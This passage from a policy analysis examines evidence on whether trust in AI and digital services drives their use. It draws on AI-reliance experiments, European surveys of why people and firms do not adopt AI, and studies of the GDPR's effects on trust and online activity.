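If we split people at the median on both measures, half count as high-trust and half as high-reliance. With a correlation of 0.425 and scores that follow the usual bell curve, about 64% of high-trust people will be in the high-reliance half, compared with 36% of low-trust people. Guessing someone's reliance half from their trust score would therefore be correct about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A popular shortcut, which adds half the correlation to 50%, overstates the difference by giving 71% against 29%. It assumes that the correlation is still 0.425 after the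 split, but splitting continuous scores into halves weakens it.

This relationship is some of the better evidence that stated trust goes with behaviour, but Warren and colleagues asked about trust after the eight decisions. By then, participants had seen how the system performed, and some may have inferred from having used it that they trusted it. Their written comments suggest that trust and checking influenced each other. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another found the AI less trustworthy when checking showed that its verdict contradicted the evidence.

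Participants' use of the AI's verdict was also an imperfect measure of reliance. They did not record their own view first, so nobody can calculate how often they switched to the AI's. Most of them read the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. The measure counts someone who read the documents and agreed with the AI the same as someone who accepted its verdict without reading them.

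People who trusted the system more were also less likely to say they had used the evidence (a correlation of −0.29) and more likely to say they had used the AI's explanation (0.26). This is better support than the surveys of software developers provided for the idea that distrust makes people check, although checking was unusually easy here because the documents were a click away on the same screen.

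Warren and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and use of the AI's verdicts, but negative correlations within all three explanation groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups barely differed in average trust or average use of the verdicts, so the three negative correlations could not combine into the positive overall one. They average −0.29, which is the overall correlation between trust and use of evidence, so they may describe use of evidence instead. If so, the main result stands, but it would be good to see it confirmed.

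### An assistant that argues with experts

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured how often people changed a decision after talking to an AI assistant, whereas Warren and colleagues measured agreement. They told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated, and then decided again. Depending on the version of the assistant, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

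Yazan and colleagues asked about two kinds of trust. Trust in the assistant's competence predicted following it (coefficient 0.209), but emotional trust did not predict it significantly. The model controls for each person's first decision, personality, knowledge of AI and frequency of chatbot use, so the coefficient is not directly comparable with the 0.425 from the fact-checking experiment. It is also only just significant (p = 0.040), and the two kinds of trust were correlated strongly enough that the model may not separate them well.

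The distinction mattered more for how far people's confidence in the experts fell. The fall was larger among people who had more trust in the assistant's competence (0.196) and smaller among those who had more emotional trust (−0.200). A survey that combined the two into a single trust score might have found no relationship.

Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. Similarly, many software developers use AI daily while doubting its accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or may have followed it strategically without thinking highly of the assistant, but they did not test either explanation.

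As in the fact-checking experiment, participants answered the trust questions after making their decision, and Yazan and colleagues say their results therefore do not establish trust as the mechanism. They also randomly varied whether the assistant was warm, with praise and emojis, and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant's job or hobbies. Either feature might have changed trust, but neither did so significantly, so the experiment could not show what happens to reliance when trust rises.

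### Students who use what they distrust

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, argue that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for help for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They doubted AI's accuracy but used it a great deal because it was private and always available, and one said it was their only option when stuck at 2 AM.

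These are believable reasons for using a distrusted tool, but eight interviews cannot show that trust and reliance are independent. The students described their own habits, and nobody recorded what they did. Pal and colleagues also use "reliance" mostly to mean how often students turn to AI, which is closer to adoption. And they compared two sources of help rather than comparing students who trust AI more with students who trust it less. Even if every student trusts AI less than teaching assistants but uses it more, the students who trust AI most might still use it most.

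### Experiments that change what people believe

A causal test would change people's trust without changing the system, and none of these studies did that. The closest approach is to tell people different things about an AI system's accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system's advice when researchers had told them it was more accurate, or when they had seen that it was.

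The experiments with descriptions are probably the best laboratory support for the second link of the trust premise, because a description can change beliefs without changing the advice. Giving participants a description also resembles what a regulator does when it certifies a product. But an accuracy figure is much more specific than knowing that a law exists. These participants also already had the advice in front of them, and persuading someone to follow an AI's answer is different from persuading them to start using AI.

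### Decades of research on automation

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence, their term for using automation or following its recommendations. They found that the average correlation between the two across people was "quite low".

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a doctoral dissertation (Patton, 2023), gives figures from a review of 14 articles on the same question. The weighted average correlation between trust and dependence was 0.15 (0.13 in the discussion), and correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If people were split at the median on both measures, about 55% of the high-trust half would be in the high-dependence half, compared with 45%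 of the low-trust half.

The highest correlation in that range, 0.71, means very little because it comes from six people. Among samples of more than 50 people, the correlations run from −0.22 to 0.45, so the fact-checking result is near the upper end. Eight of the 25 correlations that Patton lists for dependence are negative. The review included studies that measured trust at any point, so the average of 0.15 does not strictly measure how well trust predicts later behaviour.

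Patton found a stronger relationship between trust and monitoring, meaning how much people look at the automation to check on it. The average was −0.31, so people with more trust in the system tended to watch it less. This average comes from only two studies, of 35 and six people, but it is close to the −0.29 that Warren and colleagues found for trust and the use of evidence among 208 people. Trust may be a better predictor of whether people check a system than of whether they follow it.

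People can trust and use better systems more even when trust and reliance are only weakly correlated between people. Participants in an experiment often work with the same machine, so differences in their trust largely reflect differences between the participants. Experiments that vary the machine's reliability tend to find that trust and dependence both rise with it. Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, by contrast, people's dependence on an aid rose and fell with its reliability, while their trust did not change. A rule that improved products could therefore raise use even if surveyed trust stayed flat.

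### Why some correlations are much higher

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports higher correlations between trust and switch rate, from 0.80 to 0.95, because it uses the average switch rate at each level of trust across all the users in a task. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals that keep the other correlations low.

Suppose equal numbers of people give each answer on a ten-point trust scale, and the average switch rate rises by 2 percentage points per step, from 40% at the bottom to 58% at the top. Individual switch rates vary around each average with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Trust then has a correlation of 1 with the ten averages but only about 0.19 with individual switch rates. Averaging probably also helps explain why the Melbourne survey found a correlation of 0.85 between trust and use across countries but 0.48 across people.

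To estimate how much reliance would change if trust rose, a government needs the slope, here 2 points per step, and evidence that the slope is causal. Neither correlation measures that change, because the average effect can be worthwhile when the correlation is low and small when it is very high.

### What else determines reliance

Convenience explains much of the students' behaviour, and workload can have a similar effect. Someone with too much to do may rely on a machine because they would otherwise do the job badly or not at all. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that difficult tasks can even move trust and reliance in opposite directions. People who find a task hard have more reason to rely on the machine, but it may also make more visible mistakes on hard cases, which lowers their trust in it.

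The evidence on workload is less consistent than this reasoning suggests. Patton's review found no clear pattern in the few studies that varied workload and measured both trust and dependence. In one of Patton's experiments, making a warehouse task harder did not change how often people turned the automation on. In another, where people had to detect hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four levels. In a third, people's own sense of their workload affected use, as would be expected if people seek help only when they notice that a task has become harder.

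Self-confidence is a better-supported explanation. In the warehouse experiment, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in doing the task themselves. The difference between trust and self-confidence also helps predict how much people benefit from advice. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants matched faces with help from an automated system, and their trust in it minus their self-confidence correlated at 0.32 with their improvement in accuracy.

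As a result, a person who trusts AI less than someone else can still use it more. An experienced translator might rate AI translation 7 out of 10 and their own work 9, while a tourist rates the AI 5 and their own grasp of the language 1. The translator trusts the AI more but has little need for it, and the tourist will probably use it for every menu. Someone who saw only their answers to a survey about trust would expect the translator to use it more.

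## Why people and firms say they do not use AI

Few Europeans who do not use generative AI give distrust as their main reason, which suggests that it is not the main barrier to use. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 household survey. Of those who had not, 64% said the main reason was that they did not need it. Another 14% did not know how to use the tools, 9% did not know that they existed, and 7% had concerns about privacy or security.

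Two other surveys seem to show the opposite. INE, Spain's national statistics institute, found that 43.8% of the country's 21.7 million non-users cited privacy, security or protection as a reason. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025) reports that lack of trust is the top reason Americans avoid ChatGPT. In that survey, 56% of people who did not use AI for work or study chose lack of trust as the most important barrier.

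| Survey | Answers allowed | Closest option to distrust | Chose it | Said they had no need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | One | Privacy, security or safety | 7% | 64% |
| INE | Several | Privacy, security or protection | 43.8% | 67.1% |
| University of South Carolina | One | Lack of trust | 56% | Not among the published answers |

### How the question changes the answer

Eurostat's questionnaire offered five answers and told people to tick only their main reason. Attwenger (2024) explains in *Measuring how people use AI* that this was to keep the survey short, because EU law caps its length. INE's percentages add up to 207%, so Spaniards could evidently choose several reasons, and they chose two on average. The American survey asked for one answer, but the published options were cost, complexity, lack of skills, lack of trust and "other", so someone who had no use for AI had no obvious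 answer to choose.

These differences alone could produce gaps as large as the ones in the table. Here are 100 invented non-users:

| Main reason | People | Of whom worry about privacy |
|---|---|---|
| No need | 65 | 30 |
| Don't know how to use AI | 28 | 7 |
| Worry about privacy | 7 | 7 |

The share of non-users who cite privacy can change with the question format even when their reasons stay the same. Among the 100 non-users in this example, 7% cite privacy if the survey allows one answer, and 44% (30 + 7 + 7) do if it allows several. If a third survey allows one answer but leaves out "no need", the 30 people who had no need but also worried about privacy will choose privacy, and the 35 who had no other reason may skip the question. If they do, privacy gets 37 of the 65 answers, or 57%.

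The Spanish answers suggest that the number of reasons people can give strongly affects the results. The share who said they had no need for AI is almost the same as in Eurostat's survey (67% against 64%), but the shares who cited privacy or not knowing how to use the tools are several times higher. People who have no need for AI seem to say so first, and privacy is more often an additional reason. The surveys also differ in other ways. Spaniards may worry about privacy more than other Europeans do, and "lack of trust" covers other concerns besides privacy, such as doubts about accuracy.

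### How much use could reassurance add?

Eurostat's figures put a rough ceiling on what a government could achieve by removing people's concerns about privacy and security. About 67% of people did not use generative AI, and 7% of them gave these concerns as their main reason:

0.67 × 0.07 = 0.047

If a new law removed the concern and all of these people started using AI, use would rise by about 5 percentage points, from 33% to 38%. A law that reassured one in five of them would add about 1 point.

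The true figure is probably nearer 4 points. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, gives Eurostat's answers as shares of all individuals, and only 4% named privacy or security. That fits if Eurostat asked only people who go online. About 94% of individuals had recently used the internet, so about 61% were online but did not use AI, and 7% of that 61% is 4.3% of all individuals. The European Institute for Gender Equality's *Individuals* (2026) shows that the dataset has three possible denominators (all individuals, recent internet users, and people who did not use generative AI), so the same answer can easily be quoted as two different percentages.

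The same calculation with the Spanish figure gives a much higher ceiling. If 43.8% of non-users across the EU cited privacy, removing the concern could add up to 29 points (0.67 × 0.438 = 0.29). But this assumes that everyone who cited privacy would start using AI once reassured, including those who also said they had no need for it. In Spain, 67.1% of non-users said they had no need and 43.8% cited privacy, so at least 10.9% gave both reasons, and at most 32.9% cited privacy without also saying they had no need. Leaving out the people with no need lowers the ceiling to 22 points. This is still far too high, because many of the remaining people also said they didn't know how to use the tools, or didn't know about them.

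The lower ceiling, 5 points, has a weakness too, because it leaves out people who would use AI if a secondary concern were removed. Suppose a chatbot would be worth €10 a month to someone who puts the effort of learning to use it at €8 and the risk to their privacy at €6. Their main reason for not using it is the effort, so they would not be among Eurostat's 7%, but they would start using it if the privacy risk disappeared. Such people are probably uncommon among the 64% who see no need for AI, since reassurance doesn't help much when the benefit is close to zero.

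Eurostat's list also has no option for people who think AI gives wrong answers. Some of them may have chosen "other", which accounts for the remaining 6% or so of non-users. If every "other" answer were about distrust, the ceiling would rise to about 9 points (0.67 × 0.13 = 0.09). Attwenger lists trust in AI among ideas for future questions.

### What workers say

In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), 36% of American workers who did not use chatbots at work said a major reason was that their job had no use for them. Smaller shares said they were not interested (22%), did not know how to use chatbots (10%) or had employers who did not allow them (9%).

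Objections are more common among people who could use AI at work but choose not to, because this group excludes non-users who lack access. Gallup surveyed employees whose organisations make AI available. Of those who never used it, 46% preferred to keep working as they do now, according to Fortune (2026), and about four in ten were concerned about data privacy. Kemp reports that 43% were ethically opposed to AI and 39% did not believe it could help with their work.

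Gallup also put these questions to people who use AI infrequently, which makes its results more informative than most, because a worry that is just as common among users can't explain why other people abstain. Among infrequent users, 25% were ethically opposed to AI and 22% did not believe it could help with their work. Both views were considerably more common among non-users. Kemp identifies ethics and usefulness, not privacy, as what separates the two groups. Ethical opposition may include distrust of AI companies, but it may also include objections that no safety rule would address, such as a belief that people should do their own writing.

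*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest international survey of workers' reasons for not using AI. The survey covered about 55,000 workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and early 2026. Non-users could select several reasons, and those who chose more than one then had to say which was most important. Asking both questions is better than asking either alone, because it shows how common a concern is and how often it is the main one.

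American workers were less likely than Europeans to say that they had not heard of generative AI or that it was not useful for their job. About 12% of workers in the United States had not heard of it, compared with 15% to 23% in the European countries (Demirer, 2026, *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*). Bick and colleagues suggest that American employers may make workers more aware of AI and show them practical uses for it. Employer encouragement statistically accounts for most of the gap in use between the two regions. Among workers whose employer had given them neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of the rest.

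### What "no need" can hide

People may say they have no need for AI because they don't know what it could do for them. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked American workers which of up to ten important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they used AI for. At most 70% of the people who did any given task used AI for it, and for most tasks fewer than half did. Many people who see no use for AI in their job therefore probably have colleagues who use it for the same work. Workers who used AI for some tasks were more likely to use it for others, which would make sense if people discover new uses once they have learned the basics.

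The Spanish figures also suggest that "no need" reflects more than people's circumstances. Retired people have no work to do for an employer, yet 67% of pensioners who did not use AI said they had no need for it, almost the same as among employed non-users (68%). The share was highest among non-users with doctorates, at 76%, compared with 56% among those who left school early. Non-users with doctorates are an unusual group, but it seems unlikely that they have fewer uses for a chatbot than people who left school early.

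An answer of "no need" can also reflect distrust. Fortune describes a lawyer who tried AI for legal research and found that it made up information, even when she used tools built for legal work. If Eurostat asked her why she did not use AI, she could truthfully answer "no need", because a research tool that makes up information is no use to her. Some of Eurostat's 64% must have similar reasons, but nobody knows how many. A reassuring law would do little for this lawyer unless it also made the tools more accurate, because she has found by using them that they are not trustworthy enough for her work.

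Some answers are untrue. Bick and colleagues randomly divided respondents to an August 2025 survey into two groups. They asked the first group whether they had heard of generative AI, then asked those who said yes whether they used it. They asked the second group about use straight away, and offered "I have not heard of it" only as a reason for not using it. More people in the second group said they had heard of AI, and more said they used it. Because the groups were random, some people in the first must have denied knowing about a technology they used. Bick and colleagues suspect these people guessed that saying no would shorten the survey. The result was similar when the researchers repeated the experiment in early 2026.

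People may also exaggerate their distrust. Privacy is a more respectable reason for avoiding a chatbot than laziness or fear of looking foolish, and someone who has never thought about the matter may choose it because it is on the list. University of South Carolina researchers provide some evidence that stated distrust is a poor guide to use. In their analysis, worries about job losses and misinformation did not significantly predict ChatGPT use, nor did trust in government, but believing that AI is good at solving technical problems did. Comfort with AI's growing presence, which is closer to trust in AI, also predicted use, though using ChatGPT may itself make people more comfortable. The results suggest that usefulness matters more than one would expect from a survey in which most non-users blamed a lack of trust.

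### What firms say

Firms seem to give quite different reasons. In the AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry analyses Eurostat's 2025 survey of firms with at least ten employees. The most common reason for not using AI was a lack of expertise, and very few firms said AI was not useful. But Eurostat calculated these percentages only among firms that had considered AI and were not using it, which made up 11.1% of all the firms covered. Multiplying by 0.111 gives the approximate share of all firms:

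| Reason | Firms that had considered AI but did not use it | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | about 8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | about 6% |
| Concerns about violating data protection and privacy | 52.7% | about 6% |
| AI is not useful for the firm | 17.8% | about 2% |

Eurostat's own figure for expertise among all firms is 7.76%, which confirms the denominator.

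About 20% of firms used AI, so about 69% neither used it nor had considered using it, and their reasons are unknown. A bakery owner who sees no use for AI will probably never consider it, so her firm will not be counted in the 17.8%. If most of the 69% are like hers, lack of need is the main reason among firms, as it is among individuals.

When reasons for not using AI are reported as percentages of all firms, the figures partly reflect how many firms are interested in AI. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute notes that only 2.09% of medium-sized firms and 1.55% of large ones call AI not useful, and concludes that most businesses understand that it might be useful to them. But the other 98% include every firm that has never considered AI. Lack of expertise is an obstacle for 15.4% of medium-sized firms in Denmark, compared with 10.5% across the EU, although Denmark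 is one of the leaders in AI adoption. The Danish figure may be higher because more firms there have considered AI and found out what they lack, rather than because they are less expert.

The same ceiling can be calculated for firms. If every firm that cited unclear legal consequences started using AI once the law became clear, adoption would rise by about 6 points, from 20% to 26%. That would be a substantial gain, but many of these firms have other problems too. Firms could give several reasons, and since 70.3% cited a lack of expertise and 53.6% cited the law, at least 23.9% cited both. At most 29.7% cited the law but not a lack of expertise, which is about 3% of all firms. However, the ceiling leaves out firms that may never have considered AI because they assumed the law would make it too difficult.

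### More rules, clearer rules or fewer?

Supporters and opponents of regulation can both cite the complaint about unclear legal consequences in support of their views, because Eurostat's answer option doesn't distinguish between three problems. If no law settles who pays when an AI tool gives a customer harmful advice, a new rule could help. If a law exists but a firm can't tell whether it applies to its software, the firm needs guidance. If two laws impose overlapping duties, lawmakers could merge them or repeal one.

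Clearer rules reduce uncertainty, but they raise adoption only if compliance is also affordable. Suppose AI would bring a firm €20,000 a year, and its lawyer thinks compliance will cost either nothing or €50,000, with equal probability. The expected cost is €25,000, so the firm does not adopt AI. A rule that fixed the cost at €10,000 would lead it to adopt, but one that fixed the cost at €30,000 would not, even though it would also remove the uncertainty. Repealing the rule might eliminate the cost, or it might leave the courts to decide who is liable and make the firm even less certain.

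Passing a law does not quickly resolve firms' legal uncertainty. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, between two rounds of Eurostat's survey. The share of firms citing unclear legal consequences barely changed, from 52.5% in 2024 to 53.6% in 2025, though most of the Act's obligations did not yet apply. Concerns about violating data protection and privacy rose from 48.8% to 52.7%, even though the GDPR had applied since 2018. Firms can evidently remain unsure how to apply an old law to a new technology. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment that postpones the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which gives firms more time to prepare but does not clarify what the obligations mean.

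Guidance can sometimes help without any change in the law. The AI Council at BCCI cites the European Commission's guidance that the AI Act's duty to ensure AI literacy applies to a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements, and that the company should tell them about risks such as false information. But the duty is not on the Act's list of obligations that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. An owner who had feared such a fine might well start using AI after learning this.

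That owner would not have to trust AI any more than before. Someone can have complete confidence in a tool and still not know whether the law allows them to use it. Legal clarity therefore counts mainly as a direct effect of regulation. Concern about data protection is harder to classify, because a firm may be unsure what the law requires or may doubt that its AI supplier will keep customers' data safe. Only the second is a lack of trust in AI or its makers, and Eurostat's survey does not separate the two.

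## Trust and online activity before and after the GDPR

EU lawmakers wrote in the GDPR's preamble that they hoped it would create the trust a digital economy needs. It has applied since 25 May 2018, which makes it the longest test of that premise in a digital market. Organisations need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and people can ask an organisation to show, correct or delete the data it holds about them. Organisations must also report data breaches within 72 hours, and they risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2022), a review of studies of the law.

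### Trust in Google and Facebook

Researchers at the University of Mannheim timed a survey of German adults around the GDPR's start date. *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing* (Keusch, 2019) documents three waves, in April, late July and early November 2018. Each wave had between 2,046 and 2,117 respondents, and 1,269 people took part in all three. Respondents came from an online panel and matched the population on gender, age and smartphone ownership, but they were not a random sample. They rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted Google and Facebook not to share their personal data with third parties.

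The Mannheim researchers and colleagues in the United States compared people who had heard of the GDPR with people who had not. They also checked whether trust rose more among those who learned of the law between April and July. They found no significant effect in either analysis, according to Farrell (2021), who re-analysed their data for a bachelor's thesis, *Information is Power*.

In the third wave, the researchers ran an experiment. A randomly chosen half of the respondents read half a page about their rights under the GDPR, a quarter read about the rights of airline passengers, and the remaining quarter read nothing. Everyone rated their trust in Google and Facebook before and after this point in the survey. The researchers again found no evidence of an effect on trust. Farrell, using a slightly different model, estimated that the GDPR text raised trust by 0.08 points for Google and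 0.07 points for Facebook, compared with averages of about 3.7 and 2.6 among people who did not read it. Only the Google estimate was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level.

These estimates are fairly precise. Given Farrell's standard errors, the true effect is probably below 0.2 points for both companies, a very small change on an eleven-point scale. However, some people may have repeated their earlier rating to avoid seeming indecisive, which would hide part of the effect. Farrell also notes the opposite risk, that people guessed why they were being asked again and gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

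Low awareness of the GDPR could explain why the law did not raise trust more widely. Farrell cites a 2019 Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion surveys, in which only 36% of more than 27,000 Europeans had heard of the GDPR and knew what it was. But low awareness cannot explain the experiment's result, because the people in the treatment group had just read about the law.

People who read about the GDPR may have doubted that companies would obey it, or the text may have reminded them how much data companies collect. Farrell found some support for the second explanation, since those who read the text were less comfortable with Facebook sharing their data for commercial purposes. But this was one of six comparisons, each with about 350 people, and the other five showed no effect. If the text had no effect on any of the six measures, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one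 comparison would look significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26, if the comparisons are independent).

The experiment measured only the effect of knowing about the GDPR. By November 2018 the law protected both groups. If it had made companies behave better, and people had noticed, trust could have risen even among those who had never heard of the law. Neither the experiment nor the comparison by awareness would detect such a rise.

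Trends in average trust show no sign that the GDPR increased it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019) pointed to survey data in which Europeans' trust in the internet was at its lowest in a decade, and concluded that the GDPR had had no impact on consumer trust. ITIF campaigns against strict privacy rules, and its conclusion goes further than the data, because trust might have fallen even more without the law. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users, broke about two months before the GDPR began to apply and may have lowered trust. People may also distrust the internet because of fraud or false news, which the GDPR does not address. Still, the trend counts against any claim that the law visibly restored trust.

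Johnson describes annual surveys of Norwegian university students from 2018 to 2020 that also found no increase in the students' sense of control over their data. People may still value the law. In a study Johnson cites from before the GDPR applied, Polish students valued four of its rights at a combined €6.50 a month. Valuing these rights is consistent with low trust, because the right to delete data is worth most to someone who distrusts the company that holds it.

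### Trust and the decision to share data

The Mannheim researchers also used the first wave of the survey to test whether trust predicts behaviour (Bauer, Keusch and Kreuter, 2019, *Trust and cooperative behavior*). They asked 1,054 people how much they trusted university researchers not to pass on their data, then asked for permission to link each person's answers to social insurance records, which include periods of unemployment. People had reason to take the request seriously, although the researchers did not link any records.

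About 71% agreed. People who gave the highest trust rating were only about 3 percentage points more likely to agree than people who gave the lowest. The difference was about 14 points among people who answered an ordinary trust question, but slightly negative among those who instead estimated the probability that researchers would keep the data to themselves. Bauer and colleagues concluded that there was no relationship between trust and agreement. However, with a sample of this size, the margin of error on the combined 3-point difference is roughly 10 points either way, so they can rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

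General concern about privacy was a better predictor. Very concerned people were about 27 points less likely to agree than people with no concern. But the question about concern came at the end of the survey, so some respondents may have chosen an answer that fitted the decision they had already made.

The participants had all agreed to take a survey, so they were also unusually cooperative. Bauer and colleagues suggest that trust may matter more for starting a relationship than for continuing one. If so, their study could miss an effect of trust on whether people try a service for the first time, which matters to governments that want wider adoption.

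Their result also contrasts with much of the earlier research they reviewed, in which people played games with real money. Players who expected a stranger to return their money were generally more likely to send it, while broad measures of trust in other people gave mixed results. Similarly, in the study of financial advice from AI, trust in the advice itself mattered more than trust in AI in general.

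### Browsing in Europe, the United States and Brazil

If the trust premise is right, the GDPR should have led people to use the internet more, unless its direct effects were large enough to offset the increase. Simply comparing internet use before and after May 2018 cannot test this, because browsing also changes with the seasons and for many other reasons. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a group the law did not cover.

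For *Privacy Regulations and Online Search Friction*, Zhao, Yildirim and Chintagunta (2021) followed the browsing of 6,000 people from the end of January to 1 September 2018. Half lived in Britain or Spain, which the GDPR covered, and half in the United States or Brazil. Their weekly averages show how the method works:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites visited, Britain and Spain | 53.2 | 51.0 | −2.2 |
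| Websites visited, United States and Brazil | 63.1 | 58.6 | −4.5 |
| Hours online, Britain and Spain | 10.6 | 10.4 | −0.2 |
| Hours online, United States and Brazil | 16.3 | 15.6 | −0.7 |

Europeans visited 2.2 fewer websites after the GDPR, while Americans and Brazilians visited 4.5 fewer. The law's estimated effect is the difference, a gain of 2.3 websites (about 4%). Its estimated effect on time online is a gain of half an hour (about 5%).

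Zhao and colleagues' own estimates are much larger, at 14.9% more websites and 44.7% more time. They analysed activity on a logarithmic scale and counted people as spending no time online in weeks when they did not appear in the data. On that scale, going from nothing to ten minutes is a far bigger change than going from ten hours to eleven. Their estimates may therefore mostly reflect how often people were absent, and the plain averages are probably a better guide to total activity.

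Both sets of figures depend on two assumptions. One is that browsing would have changed equally in the two groups without the law. Zhao and colleagues found that the groups followed similar trends until the week before the GDPR applied, which supports this assumption, but Brazil and Spain could still have diverged that summer for other reasons. The other is that the law did not affect the comparison group. Johnson warns that it often did, because many international companies changed their practices for all their customers. If Americans also reacted to the GDPR, subtracting their reaction hides part of its effect on Europeans.

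Zhao and colleagues also found that Europeans entered 4.8% more search terms when looking for information on the same topic. Trusting websites more might lead people to browse more, because they feel safer, but it gives them no obvious reason to use more search terms. Zhao and colleagues think it more likely that the law made it harder for companies to reach customers, so people had to search longer to find what they wanted.

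The people in this study had also agreed to let a research company record everything they did online. They presumably worried less about privacy than most Europeans, so the GDPR would have reassured them less. If the law did make anxious people more willing to use the internet, the effect would be hard to detect in this panel.

### A synthetic comparison for each website

Difference-in-differences works badly when no comparison group was on the same path before the law. Synthetic control builds one by mixing several unregulated units in whatever proportions best match the regulated unit's past. Here are the weekly visits, in thousands, to an invented French website and two American ones:

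| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French website | 100 | 110 | 120 | 117 |
| American website A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| American website B | 100 | 120 | 140 | 158 |
| Half A, half B | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

Neither American website resembles the French one, but their average matches it exactly in all three periods before the law. Afterward, the average rises to 130,000 visits while the French website falls to 117,000, so the law's estimated effect is a loss of 13,000 visits, or 10%. Difference-in-differences would estimate a loss of 5,000 visits with website A as the comparison and 21,000 with website B.

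In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024) applied a more general form of this method, which also allows for hidden influences that affect some websites more than others, such as a shift to mobile phones. They studied 6,387 popular websites and compared visits that the law covered with visits by people outside the EU to websites outside the EU. They compared each regulated website with the five unregulated ones in the same industry whose earlier traffic had moved most closely with it.

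| Effect of the GDPR | After 3 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits | −4.9% | −10.0% |
| Number of different visitors | −0.8% | −6.6% |
| Visits per visitor | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Websites with a significant gain in visits | 18% | 24% |
| Websites with a significant loss in visits | 32% | 55% |

An earlier version by Miller, Schmitt and Skiera (2024), with 6,286 websites, gave the same estimates for visits.

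There is good evidence that the law caused at least some of this fall. Miller and colleagues compared each site's European traffic with its traffic from elsewhere for 1,104 websites based outside the EU. After three months, they found no significant effect among the quarter of sites with the smallest share of European visitors, but a 19.2% loss among the quarter with the largest.

The average gives a small website the same weight as a huge one, so it does not mean that Europeans spent 10% less time online. The smallest tenth of websites lost 21.5% of their visits, compared with 9.0% for the largest tenth. People may have moved some of their activity to a few favourite websites, which might partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found no similar fall when they followed people instead of websites, although their study also ended much sooner.

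Consent banners seem to explain little of the decline. The share of websites with a banner jumped from 39% to 62% when the law took effect in May 2018, but the losses in visits grew for months, rather than appearing suddenly and shrinking as people got used to clicking. They were deepest seven to nine months after the law took effect, around the time the French regulator fined Google €50 million.

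Miller and colleagues consider two other explanations more likely. The first is that websites attracted fewer new visitors because the law restricted targeted advertising, which would be a direct effect of regulation. The second is that consent requests and news of fines drew people's attention to how websites use their data and put some of them off, even though the law aimed to reassure people.

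Some of the results fit the idea that the law reassured people. About a quarter of websites gained visits. Websites in industries that handle sensitive data, where reassurance should matter most, still lost visits on average, but the loss was smaller than in other industries (7.3% against 12.4%). Miller and colleagues note that greater control over data could explain both the gains and the smaller losses, but they had no measure of trust and could not separate its effect from other causes.

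### Visits that nobody records

Consent rules create a problem for anyone who studies them, because they can reduce the number of visits that a website records without reducing the number of visits. A person who refuses tracking may read the same pages as before but disappear from the website's statistics. In other words:

recorded activity = actual activity × share of activity recorded

*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) uses data from Adobe's website analytics service on 1,084 companies to compare each website's European traffic in 2018 with its traffic in the same weeks of 2017. Recorded page views and recorded revenue both fell by about 12% after the GDPR took effect.

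If 12% of activity had gone unrecorded because of the law, actual activity would not have changed. If only 5% had, actual activity would have fallen by about 7% (0.88 / 0.95 = 0.93). Goldberg and colleagues could not observe the unrecorded share directly, so they used a model based on the rise in revenue per recorded visit, which could be explained if people who refused tracking were less valuable customers than those who accepted it. They estimated that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users withheld consent, and that actual revenue fell by at least 0.4%, according to SIEPR's *Balancing act*, a policy brief that Goldberg wrote at Stanford. Miller and colleagues quote the Goldberg team's range for actual page views as no change to a fall of 8.1%.

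Miller and colleagues' own estimates are less vulnerable to this problem because their data come from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from a panel of users. They also found a similar decline in German audience figures that do not depend on consent. They still say that recording problems could make their estimate of the decline too large, but not too small. They also cite a study of news websites that found no effect on total traffic.

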